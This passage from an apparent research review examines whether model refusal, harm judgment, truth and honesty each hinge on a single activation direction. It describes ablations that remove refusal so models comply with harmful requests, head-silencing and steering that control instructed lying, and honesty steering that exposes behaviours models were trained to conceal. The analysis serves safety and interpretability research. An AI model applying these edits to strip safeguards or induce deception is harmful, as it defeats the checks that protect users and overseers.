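The judgment of harm also seems to occupy more dimensions than the refusal. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal. In Qwen2, subtracting this harm direction made the model answer "No" for all test instructions about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average of all the categories' directions did so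 for 52%. The bottleneck reply predicts this pattern, in which the judgment varies with the subject but the response hardly changes.

Fine-tuning gives further evidence. After training on up to 400 examples of compliance, a model accepted new harmful instructions, but its measured harm signal hardly changed. But accepting a harmful instruction doesn't always mean a model recognized the harm and ignored it. A detector based on the harm signal flagged 93.9% of the harmful instructions that Llama-2 accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The detector may have missed some of the rest, or those models may not have represented them as harmful.

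*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, also separates the two steps. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The model detected harm in its middle layers, but the change that accompanied refusal grew large only in the late layers.

Whether an edit can remove the response without damaging the judgment varies between models. Deleting the refusal direction hardly affected moral judgments in OLMo-3, as described earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting this direction lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.604, while deleting random directions left it at about 0.747.

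The two models also seem to draw on different information when they refuse. For pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied activity from one request to the other along only the $k$ leading directions of the moral subspace. In OLMo-3, going from 1 direction to 16 raised the share of the full effect on moral judgment from 0.05 to 0.66. The share for refusal peaked at 0.27 with three directions and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.24. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgment included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on moral content about as much as judgment did (0.85 against 0.79), which may be why removing it did more damage there.

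### Where the analogy with truth may fail

If truth works like harm, tracking what is true corresponds to judging harm, and reporting it honestly corresponds to refusing. One reason to doubt the analogy is that refusal is a response added in training, usually with a stock opening, and an honest answer has no such opening. When a model answers a factual question, it may just output what it has retrieved. In that case, no separate step makes the answer honest, and only a lie requires an extra step.

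Judging what is true and reporting it may not be fully separate steps, because pressure to change what a model reports may also change what it judges to be true. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), giving a model a persona with a historically different worldview partly shifts its internal representation of truth.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, report what looks like a complete reversal of the model's judgment of what is true. At each layer, they computed the difference in mean activations between true and false statements, once when the model was told to be honest and once when it was told to lie. The two differences were roughly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in middle layers and nearly opposite in late layers. The same happened when a prompt told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion.

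But a truth signal that never changes could produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so its answer always agreed with the truth in the honest condition and always contradicted it in the lying condition. Let $t$ be a fixed truth signal and $a$ a signal for the planned answer, orthogonal to $t$ and growing from layer to layer. The difference in means is then proportional to $t + a$ under honest instructions and $t - a$ under instructions to lie. Their cosine similarity is

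$$\frac{|t|^2 - |a|^2}{|t|^2 + |a|^2}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 before the planned answer appears, 0 when the two signals are equally strong, and −0.8 when the answer signal is three times as strong as the other. The apparent rotation therefore doesn't show that the model has lost or reversed its record of the truth.

The same rotation occurred when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. Whatever produces it isn't specific to dishonesty, so an edit that blocks it might affect other abilities too.

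### Silencing the heads that carry out an instruction to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tried to locate the step that turns a known answer into a lie. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units in its attention blocks. They chose questions the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

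They then searched for heads to silence, starting with the one whose removal reduced lying most, then adding the best head to silence along with it, and so on. Silencing 12 heads reduced wrong answers to the ordinary error rate. In a longer example, they told the model to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, and it called him a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads silenced, it correctly called him the founder of Amazon.

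The lie seems to form at the closing tokens of the template, where Zhao and colleagues had located refusal. Huan and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate activations as if they were final ones. When they instructed it to lie about the capital of Australia, the late layers favored "Canberra" at the question mark but "Sydney" and other false answers at the closing tokens. Information about the subject of the question reached the closing tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The result reached the final token around layer 13. Disabling the MLPs at the closing tokens in the early and middle layers often made the model answer truthfully when it had been told to lie, but had little effect on honest answers.

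Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads is not a low-rank edit. Each head can write to the residual stream along up to 128 dimensions, so silencing 12 can remove as many as 1,536, counted across layers. The result shows that few components carry out the instruction, but not how many dimensions the signal has.

Yang and colleagues found a similar concentration in the same model. They replaced the outputs of a few middle-layer heads in an honest run with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. This reproduced most of the change in the answers and rotated the truth direction, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation probably have a common cause, but do not claim that one causes the other.

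Steering is closer to a test of the bottleneck, because it uses only one direction in each layer. Huan and colleagues derived these directions from 200 pairs of prompts, one instructing the model to lie and the other to tell the truth, and applied them in layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, steering toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, leaving 40% dishonest, and steering the other way reduced the honest share to 0%. At the strength that gave 60%, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%. Other directions controlled the type of lie, such as whether it was kind or malicious, or whether it was a false statement or an omission.

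All these results come from a model told to lie. Silencing the heads may only keep the instruction from affecting the answer, so that the model answers as it would have without it. The fall to 0% also began with a model already lying 80% of the time. Neither result shows that a small edit could make a model lie without being asked.

In a further experiment, steering made the model more honest when it played a salesperson, but here too the prompt gave it a reason to lie. Later work on steering honesty addresses more directly whether one direction also controls ordinary reporting.

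### Complying, guessing and lying

Truth seems harder to remove than refusal, perhaps partly because people expect more of the edit. Once refusal is removed, a model complies with harmful requests, which is what an attacker wants. A model that can't track truth can only guess. To make a model lie systematically, an edit has to preserve its knowledge of what is true and reverse what it reports.

In the bottleneck example, this is the difference between fixing $s$ and reflecting it:

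| Edit to $s$ | If $s$ controls refusal | If $s$ controls the verdict on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fix it at one suitable value | The model complies with every request | The model gives every statement the same verdict |
| Reflect it | The model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones | The model gives every statement the wrong verdict |

The two edits have the same rank, but one result is much more useful than the other. Suppose half of a set of requests are harmful, and a model is scored on refusing those and answering the rest. A model that never refuses scores 50%, and so does a model that calls every statement true when half of them are true. The first counts as a successful removal of refusal, but the second looks broken. A model that always lied would score 0%, as would one that answered only the harmful requests.

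A systematic liar also needs to track the truth. If a model's internal judgment is right 75% of the time, reflecting its verdict makes it wrong 75% of the time, but if the judgment is no better than chance, the reflected verdict is also at chance. Deleting more of the dimensions that carry truth can therefore make a model worse at lying. In their experiments, Marks and Tegmark knew which statements were true and used that to choose the sign of each shift, whereas a reflection has to take the sign from the model's own judgment.

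Models told to lie seldom reverse all their answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to judge whether simple statements were true, and instructed them to answer either correctly or incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the truth for five of the models.

| Model | Affirmative, told to be truthful | Affirmative, told to deceive | Negated, told to deceive |
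|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 | 15.9 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 | 92.2 | 61.5 |

Of the seven models, only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reversed nearly all their answers on affirmative statements, and both reversed far fewer on negated ones. A score near 50% could mean that the answers no longer depended on the truth, or that the model followed the instruction about half the time.

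Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer that each instruction called for, and the probes worked under all the instructions. They suggest that the model keeps the facts and changes its choice of token late in the network, though they note that probes can't prove this. When the model is supposed to give the wrong answer, that answer is the opposite of the truth, so any probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The result can't show whether the activations record the fact or only the planned lie.

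The available results mostly suggest that truth is no harder to remove than refusal or harm when the edits have the same goal. Yu and colleagues could turn "Yes" into "No" on nearly every true statement by deleting one direction, much as Arditi and colleagues could turn refusal into compliance. Those edits only replaced one response with another. Erasing a judgment seems hard for harm too, since its signal survived the fine-tuning that stopped refusals. The goal of the edit therefore explains more of the contrast between truth and refusal than the number of dimensions does. But these comparisons span different models and methods, and Yu and colleagues may have changed only the tendency to say "Yes".

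Extra dimensions can still protect the judgment itself. In the ten-topic example, deleting one topic's coordinate reduces accuracy on that topic to chance, but overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 95%. An edit that misses the shared step has to delete many coordinates to do much damage.

Editing a model's safety behavior can also leave it refusing rather than complying. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing the weights that models use to produce harmful replies. The models then refused even when a prompt only asked them to explain or detect harm, so the paper describes refusal as a natural fallback. A model's behavior after an edit depends on which of its other behaviors can replace the one removed.

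To lie in answer to an open-ended question, a model must also produce a specific false answer. Rejecting "Canberra" does not by itself select "Sydney". Huan and colleagues decoded false answers at the closing tokens, which shows that a model can produce them when a prompt asks for a lie. An edit meant to cause lying without such a prompt would have to trigger that process as well as reverse the verdict.

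## Which truth directions the model uses, 2026

Probes can read truth from many directions in a model's activations, but an edit changes the model's answers only if it affects directions the model uses. In 2026, researchers found more readable directions for both truth and refusal than earlier work had found. When they tested which of these directions affect the output, the results were weak for truth and much clearer for refusal.

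### Truth directions of different breadth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have some truth directions that work for every kind of statement, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. To test this, the researchers collected true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly"). They also collected several kinds of lie, including sycophantic lies, in which a model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

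In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types of statement worked on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a probe trained on all the statements together did about as well on each kind as the best specialized probe. So this model has a general truth direction, even though probes trained on a single kind of statement can miss it.

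Chat training seems to make the truth directions overlap less. In two Llama models, probes trained on the other truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training, but 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards.

The angle between two probes was a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Most pairs of probes were nearly perpendicular, even when one worked almost perfectly on the other's data. The researchers replaced the ordinary cosine similarity with one weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations:

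$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}.$$

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01. The probes $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. Weighting each coordinate by its variance raises the similarity to $0.91/1.09 = 0.83$, because the coordinate on which the probes disagree hardly varies. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary one explained 56%. A low cosine similarity between two truth probes is therefore weak evidence that the model stores truth twice.

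The researchers used INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, to separate general truth directions from domain-specific ones. They first trained probes on all domains together and found five mutually orthogonal directions that each classified truth well in every domain. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on lies about insider trading. They then deleted these directions, along with others shared by groups of domains, and trained new probes on one domain at a time. The new probes were accurate in their own domain but mostly close to chance in others.

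The researchers use INLP only to find directions, and orthogonal probes like these don't show that erasing truth takes several deletions. Their experiment with LEACE, which removes only the difference between the true and false averages, is better evidence of separate dimensions. After they erased truth for one type of statement, new probes for that type did no better than chance, while new probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly. If every type had the same difference in averages, erasing truth for one would have erased it for all. By the rank rule for contexts, erasing truth within every type must take more than one dimension.

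The difference along the extra dimensions may be small, though. Suppose the difference in means is $(1, 0)$ for one type and $(1, 0.2)$ for another, and the noise in the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02. Deleting the first coordinate removes 96% of the second type's squared difference. The remaining difference of 0.2 is still ten times the noise, so a new probe would be nearly perfect.

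### How much of the truth fits on one axis

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of 14 small models by an independent researcher, compares a single axis with a probe that can use every dimension. Its sentence pairs differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is the strongest direction among the differences between the activations for the two sentences in each pair. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

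| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts that the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, many of them obscure | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

On known facts, a single direction does nearly as well as the full probe, although 45 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. On mixed material it does much worse, because one direction has to work for every kind of statement, while the full probe can combine several. This fits the idea that truth directions differ between domains.

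The study also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts, yet the gap on that sample was just 0.011 larger than on facts it knew. The study states that the gap shrinks within each model family as the models know more, but its figures include exceptions. Of the two Gemma models, the one that knew slightly less had by far the smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). Of the two Granite models, the one that knew more had the slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). Across all 14 models, the correlation between the share of facts known and the gap is only about −0.08. These results give little support to the idea that a second truth dimension separates what a model knows from what it doesn't.

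The gap also depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Each sentence in the study ends with a period, so both sentences in a pair have the same last token. When the period was removed, the last token was the answer, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The study attributes the fall to the word's identity, which a single direction can capture. So a signal can look one-dimensional because the probe has partly learned to recognize words.

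### Steering along the readable directions

To find out which truth directions a model uses, the researchers behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* ran a causal test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. For each question $q$, they compared the correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as a different person's name:

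$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q).$$

Adding a domain-specific truth direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07.

Both effects are very small. If the correct answer was 10 times as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 10.5 times as probable (assuming natural logarithms), and a change of −0.07 makes it 9.3 times. Even on the questions where the model was most confident, the changes were only about +0.10 and −0.11. The researchers call the effects modest and note that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its answers. They do not describe a comparison with random directions, which would show how much any push of the same size changes the answers.

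The study supports two opposite views of the extra dimensions. One is that they encode truth redundantly, since truth remains readable after a researcher deletes a direction that carries it. The other is that many of them don't matter, since the direction that classified truth in every domain made the model slightly worse at picking the correct answer. The researchers suggest an explanation that would fit the bottleneck reply: a general direction may be a combination of specific ones that is useful to a probe, while only the specific ones influence the output.

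The choice of questions may also have biased the comparison against the general direction. All the questions were factual, but the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Steering along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more.

Adding directions can't show whether the model encodes truth redundantly, because adding a direction may change an answer even if deleting it would not. Testing redundancy would have required deleting the general and specific directions, separately and together, and then asking the questions again.

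### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal also has many readable directions, and researchers have tested the effect of deleting them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Several categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, that need an ability the model lacks, or that treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each category, they computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

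In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between crime and hate speech, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because repeated samples from one category gave directions with similarities of about 0.95 or more. Topic alone can't explain them either, because every category covered many topics.

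Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the directions made a model refuse nearly everything. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% of harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Steering Gemma along the direction for being treated as a person made it cite its limits as an AI in every refusal. Most of the safety directions made it object that the request was harmful or unethical.

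Joad and colleagues conclude that steering acts as a single control, partly because they compared the directions at a strength where refusal was already close to 100%, which left little room for differences. At 60% of that strength, Gemma refused between 47% and 100% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests was also an exception, since steering along it left both refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started.

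Deleting directions revealed larger differences. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model still refused after the researchers deleted one direction derived from safety refusals.

| Type of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Professional advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
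| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45 | 38 | 28 |

The researchers put the remaining refusal rate in the last four categories at about 30% to 50%, though some figures for Llama and Qwen are lower. They chose the prompts because Gemma refused them, so only the Gemma column can be read as a change from 100%.

These remaining refusals are weak evidence that safety refusals occupy several dimensions, because they may be a different behavior. A model that asks for missing information isn't objecting to the request, but the automatic judge counted some such replies as refusals, including one that asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant. A model that declines to transcribe a recording it can't hear is accurately reporting its abilities. There is no obvious reason why an edit that stops a model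 from objecting to harm would remove either response.

### One direction for many refusals

Joad and colleagues also compared directions built from different sets of prompts. The next table shows the percentage of refused prompts, drawn from all 11 categories, that each model stopped refusing after one direction was deleted. The figures for mixtures are averages over five random samples.

| Prompts used to build the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
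|---|---|---|---|
| One category, median of 11 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| One category, best of 11 | 14.1 | 39.8 | 91.8 |
| Equal mix of categories, 33 prompts | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Equal mix of categories, 55 prompts | 43.3 | 29.6 | 27.0 |
| Mix of short questions with clear refusals | 78.9 | 65.5 | 51.4 |
| Curated safety prompts | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |

A single direction can therefore stop most refusals across all the categories, even though the categories have distinct directions. It was less effective outside safety. In Gemma, the direction from short questions stopped 96% of refusals in the safety categories and 35% in the other categories.

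A direction's effectiveness doesn't come from mixing categories, although the paper's summary suggests it does. The main table lists 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen for an equal mix. In the detailed tables, however, the first two figures are the best of the five samples of short questions, and the third comes from the curated safety prompts. The equal mix did much worse, and adding more prompts to it didn't help. All the mixtures also used the harmless prompts from the curated set, which may explain some of their advantage over single categories.

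A simple model explains how many directions can yield to one. Let the difference in means for category $c$ be

$$\delta_c = w + v_c,$$

where $w$ is common to all 11 categories, $v_c$ belongs to one category, and all of these vectors are orthogonal and of length 1. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of ½, in the middle of the range found in Gemma. Suppose the model refuses when the component along $w$ is large enough. Adding any $\delta_c$ increases that component by the same amount, so every direction works equally well for steering.

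Deletion is different. Take a request from the second category, with activation $w + v_2$. Deleting the first category's direction gives

$$w + v_2 - \tfrac12(w + v_1) = \tfrac12 w + v_2 - \tfrac12 v_1.$$

Half of the refusal signal remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Now delete the average of all 11 directions, $w + \bar v$. For any category this gives

$$w + v_c - (w + \bar v) = v_c - \bar v,$$

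which has no component along $w$, so every refusal stops. A probe could still tell the categories apart from what remains. In this example the signal occupies 11 dimensions, but the model uses one and the edit deletes one.

The model predicts that deleting the hate-speech direction would stop all refusals of hate speech, but in Gemma it stopped fewer than 1% of refusals in the safety categories, which include hate speech. The model also predicts that deleting the equal mix would stop every refusal, but on average this stopped fewer than half in each language model.

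Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence of a common component. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Nearly 900 features were in the top 1,000 for every category. But most categories used the same harmless prompts, so some of these features may reflect what is unusual about those prompts.

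Truth would be equally vulnerable to low-rank removal if a model's answers depended on a component common to all types of truth. Steering along the general truth direction didn't reveal such a component. But the researchers chose that direction because it classified statements well, and the refusal results show that the method used to estimate a direction can greatly change its effect.

### When other parts of the model compensate

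A behavior may also survive a deletion because other parts of the network make up for the loss, a process called self-repair. For example, when researchers deleted the attention heads that supply a name in GPT-2 Small, other heads appeared to take over. In a larger model, later layers compensated for deleted ones, a result known as the Hydra effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, argues that some later neurons, which it calls counterweights, oppose an earlier neuron's signal even in the intact model. On this account, when an edit weakens the signal, the counterweights' opposition weakens too, so the output partly recovers without the network reacting to the damage.

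To test this, the researchers changed the earlier signal by degrees. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, and set the earlier neuron's activation according to a dose $\lambda$. The activation is normal at $\lambda = 1$, halfway between its values for the two statements at 0, and equal to its value for the opposite statement at −1. They found that a later neuron's contribution to the correct answer was roughly a straight line:

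$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$. If $E = 1 - 2\lambda$, for example, the neuron contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 after an edit removes the signal. The rule that determines its contribution doesn't change, but someone who compared only these two cases would see the neuron switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, as if a backup had turned on.

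The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. A backup that switched on at some threshold would instead produce a bend. The researchers selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere in the network.

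*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also found that, in intact models, the MLPs just after the layer where truth was most readable wrote against the truth axis. Removing that part of their output made truth more readable in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction had no effect.

The October paper disputes the cause of the compensation, but the output recovers under either explanation. However, if compensation is proportional, its size depends on how much of the signal an edit removes, so researchers can't count on a fixed amount to protect the behavior.

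The same paper measured how much the verdict depends on a few neurons. In each model, the researchers set one or two important neurons to the values they have for the opposite statement. The margin in the table is how strongly the model favored the correct answer, summed over a true and a false statement.

| Model | Neurons changed | Margin before | Margin after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
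| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The paper attributes more than half of the effect to these neurons. But the swap reverses their signal instead of removing it, so neurons that carried the whole verdict would reduce the margin by 200%. If the effect is proportional to the change in signal, removing the signal would reduce the margin by about a quarter. Even after the full reversal, the models still favored the correct answer on average, so their verdicts have substantial support from outside these neurons. A single direction could still control the verdicts, since many neurons can write along the same direction.

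The dose scale also shows a problem with deletion. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 5 and each statement is 1 away from it. Setting the activation to 0 removes the difference between the statements, but it also puts both of them 5 below neutral, five times as far as an ordinary false statement. This could push the model toward answering "False" to everything.

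Directional ablation can have the same effect, because it sets a projection to zero whether or not zero is neutral. This could explain some of the results of Yu and colleagues, who deleted directions only on true statements. LEACE avoids the problem when true and false statements are equally common, because it moves the relevant score to its overall average, which is then midway between the averages for true and false statements.

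## Whether one direction controls honest reporting, 2025 to 2026

An honesty direction, unlike a truth direction, separates a model's activations when it tells the truth from its activations when it lies, often about the same facts. Steering along a general truth direction had a very weak effect on a model's answers, but steering along an honesty direction can make a model admit what it was instructed to hide. This doesn't show that deleting the honesty direction would make an honest model lie.

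### Making a lying model honest

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted an honesty direction from 50 scenarios about admitting a mistake. In each, the system prompt gives Llama-3.3-70B a role and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. Each system prompt has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

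The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. The honesty direction $v$ is the regression's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The regression classifies an activation as dishonest if its projection onto $v$ is below the threshold $m$.

They tried three edits at layer 26 of the model's 80 layers. The simplest adds the same vector to every activation. The other two compute the projection $\rho = v^\top h$ and change the activation only if $\rho < m$:

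$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v.$$

The left-hand edit moves the projection to a fixed target $s$, and the right-hand edit reflects it across the threshold when $\alpha = 1$. They are one-sided versions of the two bottleneck edits described earlier. Both edits were large in practice. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, and the reflection used $\alpha = 4$, which puts an activation seven times as far above the threshold as it was below.

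A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios. The tested model scored 93 when instructed to be honest and 24 when instructed to deflect. Under the instruction to deflect, steering raised the score to 75 with the constant vector, 77 with the fixed target and 62 with the reflection.

The same direction also worked in settings unrelated to admitting mistakes. MASK is a benchmark that records what a model believes under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to contradict it. In the game *Among Us*, impostors lie to their crewmates, and the researchers steered only the two impostors. They also trained a copy of the model on risky financial data, which produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

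| Setting | Measure | No steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us* | Games the crewmates won | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, misaligned copy | Honest answers | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In AuditBench, an investigator agent tries to discover a hidden behavior in a model trained not to confess it. The investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% when it could steer the model along the honesty direction.

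The 95% win rate in *Among Us* probably overstates the fixed target's effect on honesty. In Herbster and colleagues' own benchmarks, the fixed target reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8%, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. Yet they attribute the wins to honesty because, they say, neither the fixed target nor the reflection measurably reduced capability. The reflection left MMLU at 78.9%, so its 80% win rate is easier to attribute to honesty.

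Steering didn't undo the emergent misalignment either. It made the misaligned copy more honest on MASK than the unsteered original model (56.3%), but the rate of misaligned answers, which training had raised from 0 to 40.7%, fell only to 24.2% with the fixed target and 20.8% with the reflection. The researchers conclude that the training did not rotate the honesty direction. However, they never extracted a direction from the misaligned copy to compare. A vector 60 degrees away from the right one still has half its length along it, and with pushes this large, that might be enough to raise the honesty score.

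### Where steering takes effect

The scores above come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When the researchers steered only the reply's tokens, honesty in the mistake scenarios reached 42 with the fixed target, compared with 77 when they steered every token. Scores under the honest and dishonest instructions differed by 69 points. Steering every token recovered 53 of those points, and steering only the reply recovered 18. The other two edits showed the same pattern.

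Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to reply. If so, much of the effect comes from changing how the model processes an instruction to lie, and less from changing how it turns knowledge into an answer. The experiments that silenced attention heads in a model told to lie had the same ambiguity. AuditBench is better evidence of a wider effect because the concealment came from training rather than a prompt.

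### Adding honesty and deleting it

All of these edits push models toward honesty. Herbster and colleagues never deleted the direction or pushed a model the other way, so their results can't show that honesty depends on that direction.

Suppose a model lies whenever its projection on an "honesty direction" $v$ falls below −2. In ordinary use the projection is 0, and an instruction to lie moves it to −4. Adding 4 to the projection returns it to 0 and makes the lying model honest. Deleting $v$ also sets the projection to 0, so it makes the lying model honest too and changes nothing in ordinary use.

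Now suppose that the model lies when its projection onto $v$ is below 2. The projection is 4 in ordinary use, and an instruction to lie moves it to 0. Adding 4 still restores honesty, but deleting $v$ in ordinary use makes the model lie. The two cases differ in where ordinary activations fall along $v$, but the steering experiment gives the same result in both.

Herbster and colleagues report that on Llama, activations from neutral text, such as MMLU questions, fall around or below the threshold $m$. The fixed-target edit therefore treats many of them as dishonest and moves them a long way, and the researchers attribute the lost knowledge to this. Yet without steering, the model answers 82.2% of those questions correctly. It doesn't seem to need a clearly "honest" projection to answer correctly, so deleting the direction might have little effect on ordinary factual answers.

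The direction may instead represent something like disclosing a failure, which is the subject of its training scenarios. The evidence for this is inconclusive, because neutral text differs from those scenarios in many other ways that could shift the projection. On the other model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed-target edit for honesty changed the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points.

Different estimates of an "honesty direction" also have very different effects. Investigators using AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool discovered 35% to 39% of hidden behaviors, fewer than with no steering. Herbster and colleagues compare their 60% cut in dishonesty on MASK with a 15% cut that other researchers reported for steering in 2025, and credit the improvement to better training scenarios and a search over layers. If one direction fails to control honesty, the reason may therefore only be that it was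 poorly estimated.

### One layer or many

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tested whether it helps to spread the push over many layers. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one telling it to act as if honest and the other as if dishonest, and took the main direction of the differences at each layer. The strength of the push at layer $\ell$ follows a bell curve,

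$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which peaks at layer $\mu$ and has width $\sigma$. The table shows honesty scores on MASK, with the single layer, the peak and the width all chosen on a quarter of the benchmark.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
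| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

Spreading the steering across layers worked better than editing a single layer in six of the seven models, and in two of them the single-layer edit made the model less honest. The distribution of strength across layers also mattered. With the same total strength in Llama-3.1-8B, an even spread over all layers scored 24.3, while an even spread over a band around the best single layer scored only 11.9, well below the score without steering.

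These gains could mean that honesty depends on different directions at different depths, and an edit at one layer would then miss some of them. But even if honesty depends on a single direction, repeated small pushes could work better than one large push because they distort each layer less and renew the signal if later layers counteract it, as the "counterweight" neurons described earlier do. Comparing the directions between layers, or using one of them at every layer, would help distinguish these explanations.

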